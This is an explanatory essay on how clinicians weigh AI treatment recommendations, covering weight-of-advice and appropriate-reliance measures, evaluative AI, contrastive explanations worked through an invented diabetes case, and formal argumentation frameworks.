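Suppose a clinician plans 20 units of insulin a day, the system recommends 30, and she prescribes 24. The weight of advice is (24 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.4, so she moved 40% of the way to the recommended dose. The weight would be 0 if she kept her own dose and 1 if she adopted the system's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If she had planned 29 units and prescribed 31, the weight would be 2, although she changed the dose by only two units. If she had planned 30, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined.

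People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an advisor's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Averaging is a sensible rule when two estimates are independent and equally good, so most people give advice too little weight.

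Doctors seem to give more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other clinicians. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British GPs to estimate the risk of bowel cancer in 20 invented patients, then showed them the estimate of an established risk calculator. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, meaning that the GPs moved on average about half of the way from their first estimate to the calculator's. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave a weight of 0.44 to an algorithm but only 0.31 to another clinician.

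Although the average was 0.54, the GPs ended up near the middle in only 12% of responses. They ignored the calculator in 29% and adopted its figure outright in 27%. The researchers had told half of the GPs how the calculator was developed and that it distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved their estimates. The antidepressant prescribers whom Jacobs and colleagues interviewed wanted this sort of validation evidence, so what clinicians request may differ from what changes their estimates.

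A more basic limitation of weight of advice is that its formula does not include the correct answer. A clinician who adopts a dangerous dose scores the same as one who adopts a safe dose. The midpoint is also not always a good compromise. If a clinician planned 20 units because the patient's kidneys are failing, and the system never received the kidney results, the midpoint of 25 units may be too much. A choice between gliclazide and an SGLT2 inhibitor has no midpoint. For choices like this, researchers can report the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the system's answer.

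### One hundred decisions

The effect of switching to the system's recommendation depends on which disagreements the clinician switches in. Suppose she makes 100 treatment decisions and her own plan would be right in 60. The system is right in 70, and its errors are independent of hers. Both are right in 42 cases (60% of 70), only the clinician in 18, only the system in 28, and neither in 12.

If the clinician switches in the same share s of disagreements whether she or the system is right, she keeps the 42 decisions that both got right. She gains 28s decisions that only the system got right and loses 18s that only she got right, for a total of 60 + 10s. The maximum is 70, which she reaches by always switching, so that her own judgment contributes nothing.

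Now suppose she can partly tell the cases apart. She switches in 80% of cases where only the system is right and in 20% of those where only she is right. She then makes 42 + 22.4 + 14.4 = 78.8 correct decisions, more than either would alone. She has switched in 26 of the 46 cases where exactly one of them was right. If she had picked 26 of those 46 at random, she would have been right in only about 66 of the 100 cases.

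If a system is right in only 50 cases, a clinician who switches to its recommendations indiscriminately will be right in 60 − 10s cases, so the more she switches, the worse she does. But even this system is useful to a clinician who can tell when its recommendation is better than her own.

| | System right in 70 | System right in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 30 |
| Only the clinician right | 18 | 30 |
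| Only the system right | 28 | 20 |
| Neither right | 12 | 20 |
| **Correct decisions if the clinician:** | | |
| never switches | 60 | 60 |
| switches in half of disagreements, whoever is right | 65 | 55 |
| always switches | 70 | 50 |
| switches in 80% of cases where only the system is right and 20% where only she is | 78.8 | 70 |
| always sides with whoever is right | 88 | 80 |

In the same example, suppose an explanation makes the discriminating clinician 10 percentage points more likely to switch in every kind of disagreement, raising her switching rates from 80% to 90% and from 20% to 30%. Her total rises from 78.8 to 79.8 with the better system and falls from 70 to 69 with the worse one. The explanation is equally persuasive in both cases and doesn't help her discriminate in either. Researchers who tested only the better system would find a small benefit and might overestimate what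 the explanation did. Fok and Weld make this criticism of a group of earlier studies in which explanations improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI system was much more accurate than the people, and people with explanations never did better than the system alone.

The arithmetic rests on the assumptions that every patient has exactly one right plan, all mistakes are equally bad, checking a recommendation takes no time, and the clinician keeps her plan when the system agrees with it. The 80% and 20% are invented. Assuming independence is probably too generous, because clinicians and systems tend to find the same patients difficult. In the extreme case, the better system would be right for all 60 patients the clinician gets right and for 10 more, so even perfect discrimination would give only 70 right plans.

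Finally, the clinicians in the example either keep their own plan or accept the recommendation, so the 12 cases in which both are wrong stay wrong. Real clinicians can also form a third plan. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians sometimes adapted a poor recommendation into a better plan.

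### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many studies measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people end up agreeing with. In the example, the better system is wrong 30 times, and the discriminating clinician abandons a correct plan to follow it in only 3.6 of those cases. But if she and the system chose the same wrong drug in all 12 cases that both got wrong, she would agree with 15.6 of its 30 errors, and her over-reliance would be 52%. The system would not be responsible for most of that figure, because she would have made 12 of the 15.6 errors without it.

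Schemmer and colleagues therefore record the person's decision before the advice as well as after it, and count only the cases where exactly one of the two was right at first. This gives two measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with only the system right in which the person switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with only the person right in which she keeps her answer.

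The discriminating clinician scores 80% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A clinician who always switches to the AI's recommendation scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so persuasion raises AI reliance and lowers self-reliance.

Definitions still differ on one case when there are more than two treatments. Suppose the system recommends the right treatment, but the clinician switches from her own wrong choice to a third treatment that is also wrong. The formula in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) counts this as a failure to follow good advice, while the formula in *Knowing About Knowing* excludes it.

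On these measures, explanations seem to persuade people to follow the AI more than they help them tell good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature attributions, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In a study of 200 people by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023).

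*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that an overall score can improve without evidence that people are better at rejecting wrong advice. In this experiment, adding plain-language explanations improved the overall score, appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice.

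*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to recognise which cases to follow it in. With the better system, a clinician who switches in half of disagreements, regardless of the case, gets 65 decisions right. She could get 5 more right by always switching, and a further 18 by learning to recognise who is right. An explanation that only persuades her to switch can help with the first 5 but not the further 18.

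This evidence applies only partly to clinicians. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Explanations had mixed effects. The measures also require a known correct answer, which is easy to supply for a quiz question. For treatments, the only standard may be an expert panel's opinion, so a physician who keeps a defensible plan that the panel disliked will count as relying too little on the system.

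### Can the clinician check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, which would account for why explanations so rarely help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In their example, an AI system reports whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and solve the maze herself only if the path crosses a wall. Together they can outperform both the user alone and the system alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In the example of 100 decisions, the user and the better system would achieve this with more than 70 correct.

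Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, recommendations with a confidence score and no explanation achieved it too. The one comparison about treatment, which used feature attributions for sepsis, did not show complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public, so the list illustrates their theory better than it tests it.

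Fok and Weld also describe a maze with three exits, where the user wants the nearest one. Choosing a treatment is more like this puzzle than like simply finding a path. Drawing the path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because another exit may be nearer, but they predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would work. Similarly, a clinician cannot tell from the evidence for an SGLT2 inhibitor whether it is better than gliclazide unless she also sees the evidence for gliclazide. Even with both, she cannot fully verify the choice, because chance affects how the patient fares and she will observe the outcome of only one treatment. Fok and Weld accept that chance limits verification and that some problems have no demonstrably correct answer.

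That would make most explanations of treatment useless if the clinician had to verify the whole conclusion, but she can verify much of what it is based on. She can open the guideline, compare the HbA1c on the screen with the laboratory report, and see whether the system had the letter. These checks are better at exposing a bad recommendation than at confirming a good one. One letter about ketoacidosis that the system did not have may be enough to reject the SGLT2 inhibitor, whereas a dozen successful checks would not prove that this man will do better on it. An explanation designed for checking should therefore mainly improve relative self-reliance, which the explanations in the experiments above improved least.

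Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify it. This seems right when the explanation gives medical reasons, which a clinician can check against the guideline, but wrong when it describes what the system did. If a clinician reads that the system looked for previous ketoacidosis when it did not, she may skip that crucial check herself.

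### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller thinks that for many decisions the software should not recommend anything. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do, then gives you the evidence for and against that plan and any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. The poll measured which friend people like, not which one improves their decisions.

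He calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from an image and some facts about the patient. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. If the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images. In the diabetes case, the clinician would enter gliclazide and see that it lowers glucose but carries a higher risk of hypoglycaemia. She could then look at the SGLT2 inhibitor and see that it reduces admissions for heart failure but can cause genital infections and ketoacidosis.

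Miller's main reason is that a recommendation fixes attention on one option, so people look for support for it and neglect the rest. He also wants clinicians to control which options they examine. The design matches research on experienced decision makers, who tend to find a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that criticises the clinician's own plan helps with that search.

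Miller himself raises the objection that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Experiments have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each hypothesis than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, although under-reliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the pros and cons.

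The quality of the system may explain some of the disagreement. Withholding the recommendation will probably make people switch less, both when they should and when they should not. In the 100 decisions, the clinician would then miss some of the 28 cases in which only the better system is right, but she would avoid switching to a wrong answer in some of the 30 cases in which she is right and the weaker system is wrong. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports similar results. A system that recommended an answer reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, while one that supplied analysis without a direct recommendation reduced both problems when the AI performed poorly.

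The closest evidence on treatment does not favour withholding a single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and advice that was often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment decided no worse than those who saw a list of options to consider or to avoid. The study only partly tests Miller's proposal, because the system chose the options on the lists, whereas Miller wants clinicians to choose which options to examine.

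Evaluative AI also takes time and effort, and Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the clinician can explore. A hospital meeting about a patient's cancer treatment might qualify, but a 20-minute appointment about antidepressants would not. Even when there is time, evaluative AI does not help establish how much each outcome matters to the people affected, as Miller concedes in a comparison of designs. This gap is small in a tool for diagnosing skin lesions but larger when the choice depends on whether a patient would rather risk an infection or a hospital admission.

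Miller criticizes contrastive explanations as designers usually build them, because they give only evidence for the recommended option and against the others. A clinician who asked why the system did not choose gliclazide would learn its drawbacks but none of its advantages. He suggests that software could instead set out the trade-offs between any two options, including two it would not have recommended.

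## How does a contrastive explanation answer "why not my treatment?"

The trade-offs that Miller wants software to set out depend on which two treatments the clinician is comparing. If she planned to prescribe gliclazide, "the SGLT2 inhibitor lowers glucose" doesn't answer her question, because gliclazide lowers glucose too. Philosophers of science have studied what counts as an answer, and the formal definitions of contrastive explanation in AI come from their work.

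### Fact, foil and difference

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to know. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image* (1980), he calls the term "explains" "radically context-dependent". He breaks a why-question into a topic, a contrast class and a relevance relation. The topic is what happened, here the recommendation of an SGLT2 inhibitor. The contrast class is the set of possibilities the questioner has in mind, which might be the SGLT2 inhibitor, gliclazide, a DPP-4 inhibitor and no second drug. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason the questioner will accept. Two clinicians may ask the same question in the same words, one wanting medical reasons and the other the steps of the computation.

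*Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses "foils" for the members of the contrast class that did not come true. Explaining the fact, the member that did come true, roughly means showing what set it apart from the foils. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to some versions of "Why did Adam eat the apple?" but not to others. For a treatment recommendation, the fact is the treatment the system chose.

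Stating the foil also makes the explanation less dependent on its audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* make the general point that dependence on context can sometimes be removed by stating the feature that varies. A colleague who sees "compared with gliclazide" at the top of the screen can judge the answer without knowing who asked.

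In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that explaining a contrast requires a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He calls this the difference condition. For example, a drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in others, but it does not explain why India had a famine when another country with a drought did not. India's failure to store food might explain that.

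This condition rules out much of what a system could truthfully display. For example, the invented patient's high HbA1c despite metformin helped cause the recommendation, and a rule trace would list it. But the high HbA1c explains only why he needs a second drug, since it would support gliclazide equally well.

Lipton's condition is stricter than that of the philosopher David Lewis, who required only a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis explained his visit to Monash University instead of Oxford by citing an invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. "The SGLT2 inhibitor lowers glucose" has the same defect. It passes Lewis's test because that drug's effect on glucose could never be a reason to prescribe gliclazide, but it fails Lipton's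 because gliclazide also lowers glucose.

Lipton leaves two difficulties open. The first is that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients, and here there is one patient who will take one drug. This is less of a problem for software than it looks, because a program that ranks treatments has usually scored both, and a developer can compare the two calculations. The second is what to say when some differences favor one treatment and some favor the other, as happens in nearly every choice between treatments.

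Miller brought these ideas into AI. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed research in philosophy and psychology and reported that people select an explanation from the many causes of an event by looking at the difference between fact and foil. Miller later wrote a formal definition, which *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates and revises. In this definition, the thing to explain is a pair, ⟨fact, foil⟩, where the fact occurred and the foil did not. The explanation is also a pair, ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩, which gives the same variables one value for the fact and another for the foil. For the invented patient, X could be heart failure, which leads to the SGLT2 inhibitor if present and to gliclazide if absent. Whether a pair counts as an explanation depends on what the questioner already knows.

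Miller also allowed contrastive questions in which both events happened. For example, a clinician might ask why the system recommended an SGLT2 inhibitor for this man but gliclazide for a similar patient yesterday.

### The diabetes case with numbers

A system can compute a contrast from weighted scores. Suppose it gives each drug a score between 0 and 1 on four criteria, where higher is better. It multiplies each score by a weight for the criterion's importance and adds the results. The numbers below are invented and have no clinical meaning.

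| Criterion | Weight | A: SGLT2 inhibitor | B: gliclazide | Weighted difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.06 |
| Heart failure | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.16 |
| Avoiding hypoglycaemia | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.10 |
| Avoiding infection | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | **0.76** | **0.61** | **+0.15** |

The weighted difference for glucose control, for example, is 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.06. The four differences add up to 0.15, which is A's lead over B, so they account for the whole ranking.

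A bar chart explaining A's score alone would show two equally strong reasons for the SGLT2 inhibitor, because glucose control contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the total and avoiding hypoglycaemia contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. But compared with gliclazide, the SGLT2 inhibitor does better on avoiding hypoglycaemia and worse on glucose control. A clinician who planned gliclazide because it lowers glucose well would see her own reason shown in this chart as support for the other drug.

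The differences also change with the foil. Suppose a DPP-4 inhibitor scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 on the same criteria, for a total of 0.59. The SGLT2 inhibitor is better than this drug on glucose control (+0.06) and no different on hypoglycaemia. The differences on heart failure (+0.16) and infection (−0.05) are the same as before. The answer to "why not gliclazide?" would mislead a clinician who had planned a DPP-4 inhibitor, even though the patient, the system and the recommendation are the same.

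A weighted sum lets the system weigh differences that favour different drugs. Gliclazide's two advantages add up to 0.11. The difference on heart failure is larger than that by itself, but the difference on hypoglycaemia is not. A short explanation could therefore read: "Gliclazide should lower his glucose more and carries less risk of infection, but the SGLT2 inhibitor's benefit in heart failure outweighs both." This addresses Miller's complaint that contrastive explanations usually leave out the foil's advantages. Those advantages are already in the calculation as negative numbers, so a developer would have to choose to hide them.

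Whether one difference outweighs another depends on the weights, however. Suppose the man has had several genital infections and would accept a higher risk of admission to avoid another. If his clinician moves 0.2 of the weight from heart failure to infection, gliclazide scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.66. Only the weights have changed, so the explanation should display them next to the differences.

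### Changing the treatment or changing the patient

A contrastive explanation keeps the patient as he is, whereas a counterfactual one changes something about him. In the example, if the man did not have heart failure, A's score on that criterion might fall from 0.9 to 0.5. This would lower its total to 0.60, and the system would recommend gliclazide, whose total would still be 0.61.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, note that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations. They are easy to confuse because when a system can give only two answers, any change that stops it from recommending A makes it recommend B, so the two explanations tend to contain the same information. With more options, the explanations can differ, because the change may lead to a third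 treatment that the clinician never considered. Philosophers' terminology adds to the confusion, since they also call a foil "counterfactual" simply because it did not happen.

For the clinician in the invented case, the counterfactual may be more useful than the four weighted differences. Suppose the system also has a rule against SGLT2 inhibitors for anyone who has had ketoacidosis. If she reads that it would have recommended gliclazide had the record contained such an episode, she will realise that it never had the old letter. The weighted differences would not show her this, but they do show how the two drugs compare for a patient who has never had ketoacidosis, which the counterfactual does not.

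There are also many possible counterfactuals, and someone has to select one. In Lipton's version of this problem, we can hardly say what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had not won the race, because he could have lost in so many ways. Specifying that he lost to Christie narrows the possibilities, and so does holding fixed whatever the two runners had in common. A foil narrows the possibilities for a recommendation in the same way. Many differences could stop the system from recommending an SGLT2 inhibitor, including kidney disease, an allergy and a different set of weights, but fewer would lead it to recommend gliclazide.

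### Where the foil comes from

The clinician can state the foil herself by entering her plan before she sees the recommendation. This is the only method that is sure to address her actual question. But it takes time, and the advice then comes across as criticism of a decision she has already made, which people tend to dislike. Electronic prescribing could save that time, because the system can take the foil from an order she has already started, such as one for gliclazide. By then, though, she is more committed to her plan.

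Alternatively, the system can predict the foil from past decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a developer could even train a model on one clinician's earlier choices. The clinician would have nothing to enter, but the developer needs a good record of what clinicians chose without help. The prediction will also sometimes be wrong, and is likely to be wrong when it matters most. If a clinician usually follows NICE but departs from it today because of a letter, a model of her habits would predict the SGLT2 inhibitor, and the system would detect no disagreement to explain.

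The third source is the usual treatment, which a developer can take from a guideline. This takes little work and is easy to defend, but it is useless when the system follows the guideline, as in the diabetes case.

Many existing methods avoid the problem by comparing the recommendation with the system's second-ranked treatment. This needs no information about the clinician, so the comparison may not be with the treatment she had in mind. In the example, gliclazide is the runner-up, so the method would pick the right comparison by chance. A clinician who had planned a DPP-4 inhibitor would get an explanation about hypoglycaemia, on which her drug is as good as the recommended one. In an exercise-choice task, Buçinca and colleagues found that about 63% of the time, the runner-up matched the choice their model predicted people would make.

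A sensible design would probably start with the best available guess at the clinician's plan and let her change it. She then has to state her plan only when the guess is wrong. This works only if she notices the mismatch, so the screen has to show the foil prominently.

### Contrasts in a diabetes prototype

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) describes contrastive explanations in a prototype for type 2 diabetes. An ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, and this one covers nine kinds of explanation. The researchers first talked with three diabetes specialists about the support clinicians need when applying guidelines. They then built the prototype and had clinicians use it to work through a complicated patient case.

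The prototype gave contrastive explanations for deciding between drugs, and traces of the guideline steps behind a suggestion. According to the companion paper, *Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020), clinicians could also get a counterfactual by changing a factor on the treatment screen. The paper's example is "What if the patient had an ASCVD risk factor?", where ASCVD is disease caused by narrowed arteries. To answer, the system would have to add this factor to the patient's other data, consult the American Diabetes Association's guideline and arrive at a new drug.

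In the worked contrastive example, a clinician wants to know why the system chose Drug B over the clinician's drug. The system derives that the clinician's drug is not sufficient, because the patient has high blood glucose, and that the guideline recommends Drug B over it. The explanation on the screen reads "Guidelines recommend Drug B for this patient".

By Lipton's standard, this answer is incomplete. High glucose counts against the clinician's drug only if the recommended one would lower it more, and neither statement includes that comparison. The guideline's preference is a real difference between the drugs, but it doesn't explain why the guideline prefers one of them. Chari and colleagues' definition may be part of the problem, because it applies the word "foil" to the facts behind the alternative rather than the alternative itself. A system can therefore satisfy the definition by giving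 facts for its own choice and facts against the other, without comparing the drugs on the same criterion.

These clinicians also needed other kinds of explanation more than contrastive ones. More than half the time, they needed either contextual explanations, which draw on the patient's wider situation, or "everyday" ones, which were largely rules of thumb from clinical experience. The study was small and was meant to gather requirements. The researchers wrote some of the explanations into the prototype in advance and did not measure whether any explanation improved a decision.

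### What happened when people used contrastive explanations

Buçinca and colleagues did measure decisions, although their participants were lay people choosing exercises. They worked with an expert in exercise science to design a task that resembled choosing a treatment. Participants read about a fictional person and picked the best of seven exercises for that person's fitness, goals and preferences. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active, and she wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates, while many people would choose resistance training.

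The researchers recruited 800 American adults online, excluded those who had answered carelessly or very slowly, and analysed the remaining 628. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 questions in one of five randomly assigned conditions, then another five without help:

- No AI: participants received no suggestion or explanation.
- Unilateral: the AI made a suggestion and listed everything in its favour.
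- Predicted foil: the AI compared its suggestion with the exercise that lay people would probably choose, labelled as "many people's choice".
- Random foil: the screen looked the same, but the researchers had picked the other exercise at random.
- Stated foil: participants chose first, and the AI then compared its suggestion with their choice. If the two matched, they got a unilateral explanation.

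The researchers computed the contrasts in the same way as in the diabetes table. They multiplied each exercise's scores by weights learned from the expert's choices, subtracted one exercise's weighted scores from the other's, and kept the criteria on which the exercises differed. GPT-4, a language model, then turned the result into prose. The predicted foils came from a second set of weights, learned from 100 choices by 20 lay people. In 69% of cases, these weights correctly predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer.

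The main outcome was skill, meaning the share of correct answers on the last five questions, adjusted for the first five.

| Condition | Skill afterwards, without AI | Accuracy with AI | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| Unilateral | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | not given in the text | 54% |
| Stated foil | 43% | 57% | 59% |

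Participants who saw a predicted foil learned more than those who saw unilateral explanations, averaging 47% against 39% on a five-question test. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons) but amounted to less than half a question. Participants in all three contrastive conditions scored higher than those without AI, while those given unilateral explanations did not reliably do so.

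The evidence on which foil works best is weaker. A predicted foil did better than a random one, but only at p = 0.09. A stated foil, which by definition matches the person's choice, did no better than a predicted one and did not clearly beat unilateral explanations. Participants in the stated-foil condition also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted foil. It seems that an explanation can lose the advantage of addressing someone's real choice if it comes across as a correction.

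Contrastive explanations taught people something but did not make them more accurate while they had the AI's help. The AI was right on ten of the 14 questions, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 71%, well above what participants achieved. The explanations also did not help people discriminate between good and bad advice. On the four questions where the AI was wrong, people with AI help got 14% right, compared with 29% for those without it.

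The experiment's design may partly explain this. The predicted foil was wrong on every question, and when the AI was also wrong, it suggested the answer that lay people were most likely to pick. Participants in the predicted-foil condition therefore never faced the situation of the clinician with the letter, whose own plan is right and whose system is wrong. Participants in the stated-foil condition could face it, and the AI would then argue against their correct choice. Earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide first, but that benefit did not appear in this experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice may be persuasive enough to cancel it.

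The wording probably made the explanations more persuasive. The GPT-4 prompt limited the foil's advantages to one opening sentence and reserved the bullet points for the advantages of the AI's suggestion. A more even comparison might have reduced over-reliance, but nobody tested one.

It is also unclear how much of the learning would carry over to clinicians. The participants knew little about exercise, so a single sentence about what pilates does could fill a gap in their knowledge. A doctor might learn from a contrast about a recently revised guideline or an unfamiliar drug, but probably much less from one about two drugs she prescribes every week. The researchers tested skill within the same session, so we don't know how long the gain lasts. Participants who were more willing to consider opposing views also gained more from predicted foils, scoring 52% afterwards compared with 42% for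 the rest.

### Objections

A system that guesses the wrong foil answers a question the clinician did not ask. The difference between predicted and random foils was small, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise suited their fictional people in some way, whereas a treatment picked at random would usually be useless or harmful. A wrong foil can also influence the decision. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the displayed foil than people who had not seen it, and this happened about equally often with random and predicted foils. Naming an alternative seems to make people consider it, whatever its quality. Letting the clinician replace the foil makes the explanation relevant but does not prevent this influence. A safer rule would be to restrict automatic foils to treatments that a competent clinician might choose for the patient.

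A more serious objection is that a difference in scores does not measure a difference in treatment effect. The +0.16 for heart failure is a weight multiplied by a difference in ratings, both on scales the developer chose, so it does not mean 16 fewer admissions per 100 patients. If the scores come from a model that predicts what clinicians usually prescribe, the difference is even less informative, because the contrast then explains only prescribing habits.

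One reply, based on van Fraassen's relevance relation, is that the score difference is a correct and faithful answer if the clinician is asking why the system ranked the drugs as it did. It misleads only if she takes it to show which drug will help her patient more. But that mistake is natural, and a label on the screen would do little to prevent it. It would be better to put an estimate from trials next to each difference, such as admissions per 1,000 patients on each drug. This is hard to do for this patient because NICE's figures on admissions do not compare the two drugs. Where no trial or meta-analysis compares the drugs on an outcome, the explanation should include that fact, since the clinician may otherwise assume that the score provides the comparison.

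Counterfactual explanations may describe an impossible patient. Deleting "heart failure" from the record leaves a man who takes drugs for heart failure and has a scan showing a weak heart, but does not have the disease. Real patient records contain almost nobody like him, so there is little reason to trust the output of a model trained on them. The developer can change the related entries together or allow only combinations that occur among real patients. The resulting counterfactual is more believable but less informative, because the clinician can no longer tell which change altered the recommendation. The man cannot get rid of his heart failure, but this matters less because the clinician only needs to know what the advice depends on. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, may want a counterfactual she can act on. The weighted score mostly avoids the problem of impossible patients because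 heart failure enters the calculation in one place.

The weighted score has a different weakness in that it cannot represent one reason defeating another. If a developer added the old episode of ketoacidosis as a fifth criterion, it would become one more negative number, which a large enough benefit in heart failure could outweigh. Clinicians, however, treat a previous episode as a reason not to prescribe the drug at all, unless they learn something that undermines that reason, for instance that the diagnosis in the letter was a mistake. An argumentation framework can represent this kind of reasoning, and a system can also compute contrastive explanations from it.

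## How does formal argumentation represent a choice between treatments?

Formal argumentation keeps the reasons for and against each treatment separate instead of adding them up. Someone writes down the arguments and notes which ones attack which others, and software then works out which arguments can be accepted together.

### Arguments and attacks

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard definition of an argumentation framework in 1995. A framework is a pair ⟨Args, Attacks⟩, where Args is a set of arguments and Attacks is a set of ordered pairs of arguments. If (x, y) is in Attacks, then x attacks y. People usually draw the framework as a graph, with an arrow for each attack. The calculation depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on the content of the arguments.

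Hunter and Williams (2016), in *Aggregating Evidence about the Positive and Negative Effects of Treatments*, illustrate attack and defence between arguments with a journey home. The news of a strike defeats the argument "Let's take the metro", but that argument wins again if someone adds that most trains are still running. The third argument supports the first only by attacking the second, and this indirect support is called defence.

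Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support*, apply Dung's definitions to treatment decisions. In plain words, they are:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set defends an argument if some member of the set attacks each of that argument's attackers.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
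- The grounded extension is the smallest admissible set that contains every argument it defends. To find it, software starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the ones they defend, and repeats until nothing changes.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension. The grounded extension contains only the arguments that a sceptic would have to accept. A preferred extension is a position a clinician could hold and defend against every objection in the graph.

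### The diabetes case as a graph

The invented case needs four arguments:

- **a**: give the SGLT2 inhibitor, because he has heart failure.
- **b**: give gliclazide, because it will lower his glucose.
- **c**: do not give the SGLT2 inhibitor, because he has had ketoacidosis.
- **d**: the record of ketoacidosis is an error.

Arguments a and b attack each other because the clinician will add only one drug for now. Argument c attacks a, and argument d attacks c.

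| Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | empty | {a} and {b} |
| a, b, c | {c, b} | {c, b} |
| a, b, c, d | {d} | {d, a} and {d, b} |
| a, b, c, d, with a ranked above b | {d, a} | {d, a} |
| a, b, c, with a ranked above b | {c, b} | {c, b} |

With only a and b, each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions and either drug is defensible. This might reflect equipoise, or it might mean that nobody has written down the argument that would settle the choice. The clinician can't tell which from the graph. Here an argument is missing, because the graph doesn't yet include NICE's ranking, which places the SGLT2 inhibitor well ahead of gliclazide.

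Suppose the clinician now enters the old letter about ketoacidosis. Nothing attacks c, so it belongs to the grounded extension. It defeats a, the only attacker of b, so b belongs to the extension too. The recommendation is now gliclazide, although nobody has given a new reason for it. If the clinician follows the arrows, she can see that the case against the SGLT2 inhibitor depends entirely on c, so she should check the letter before she prescribes.

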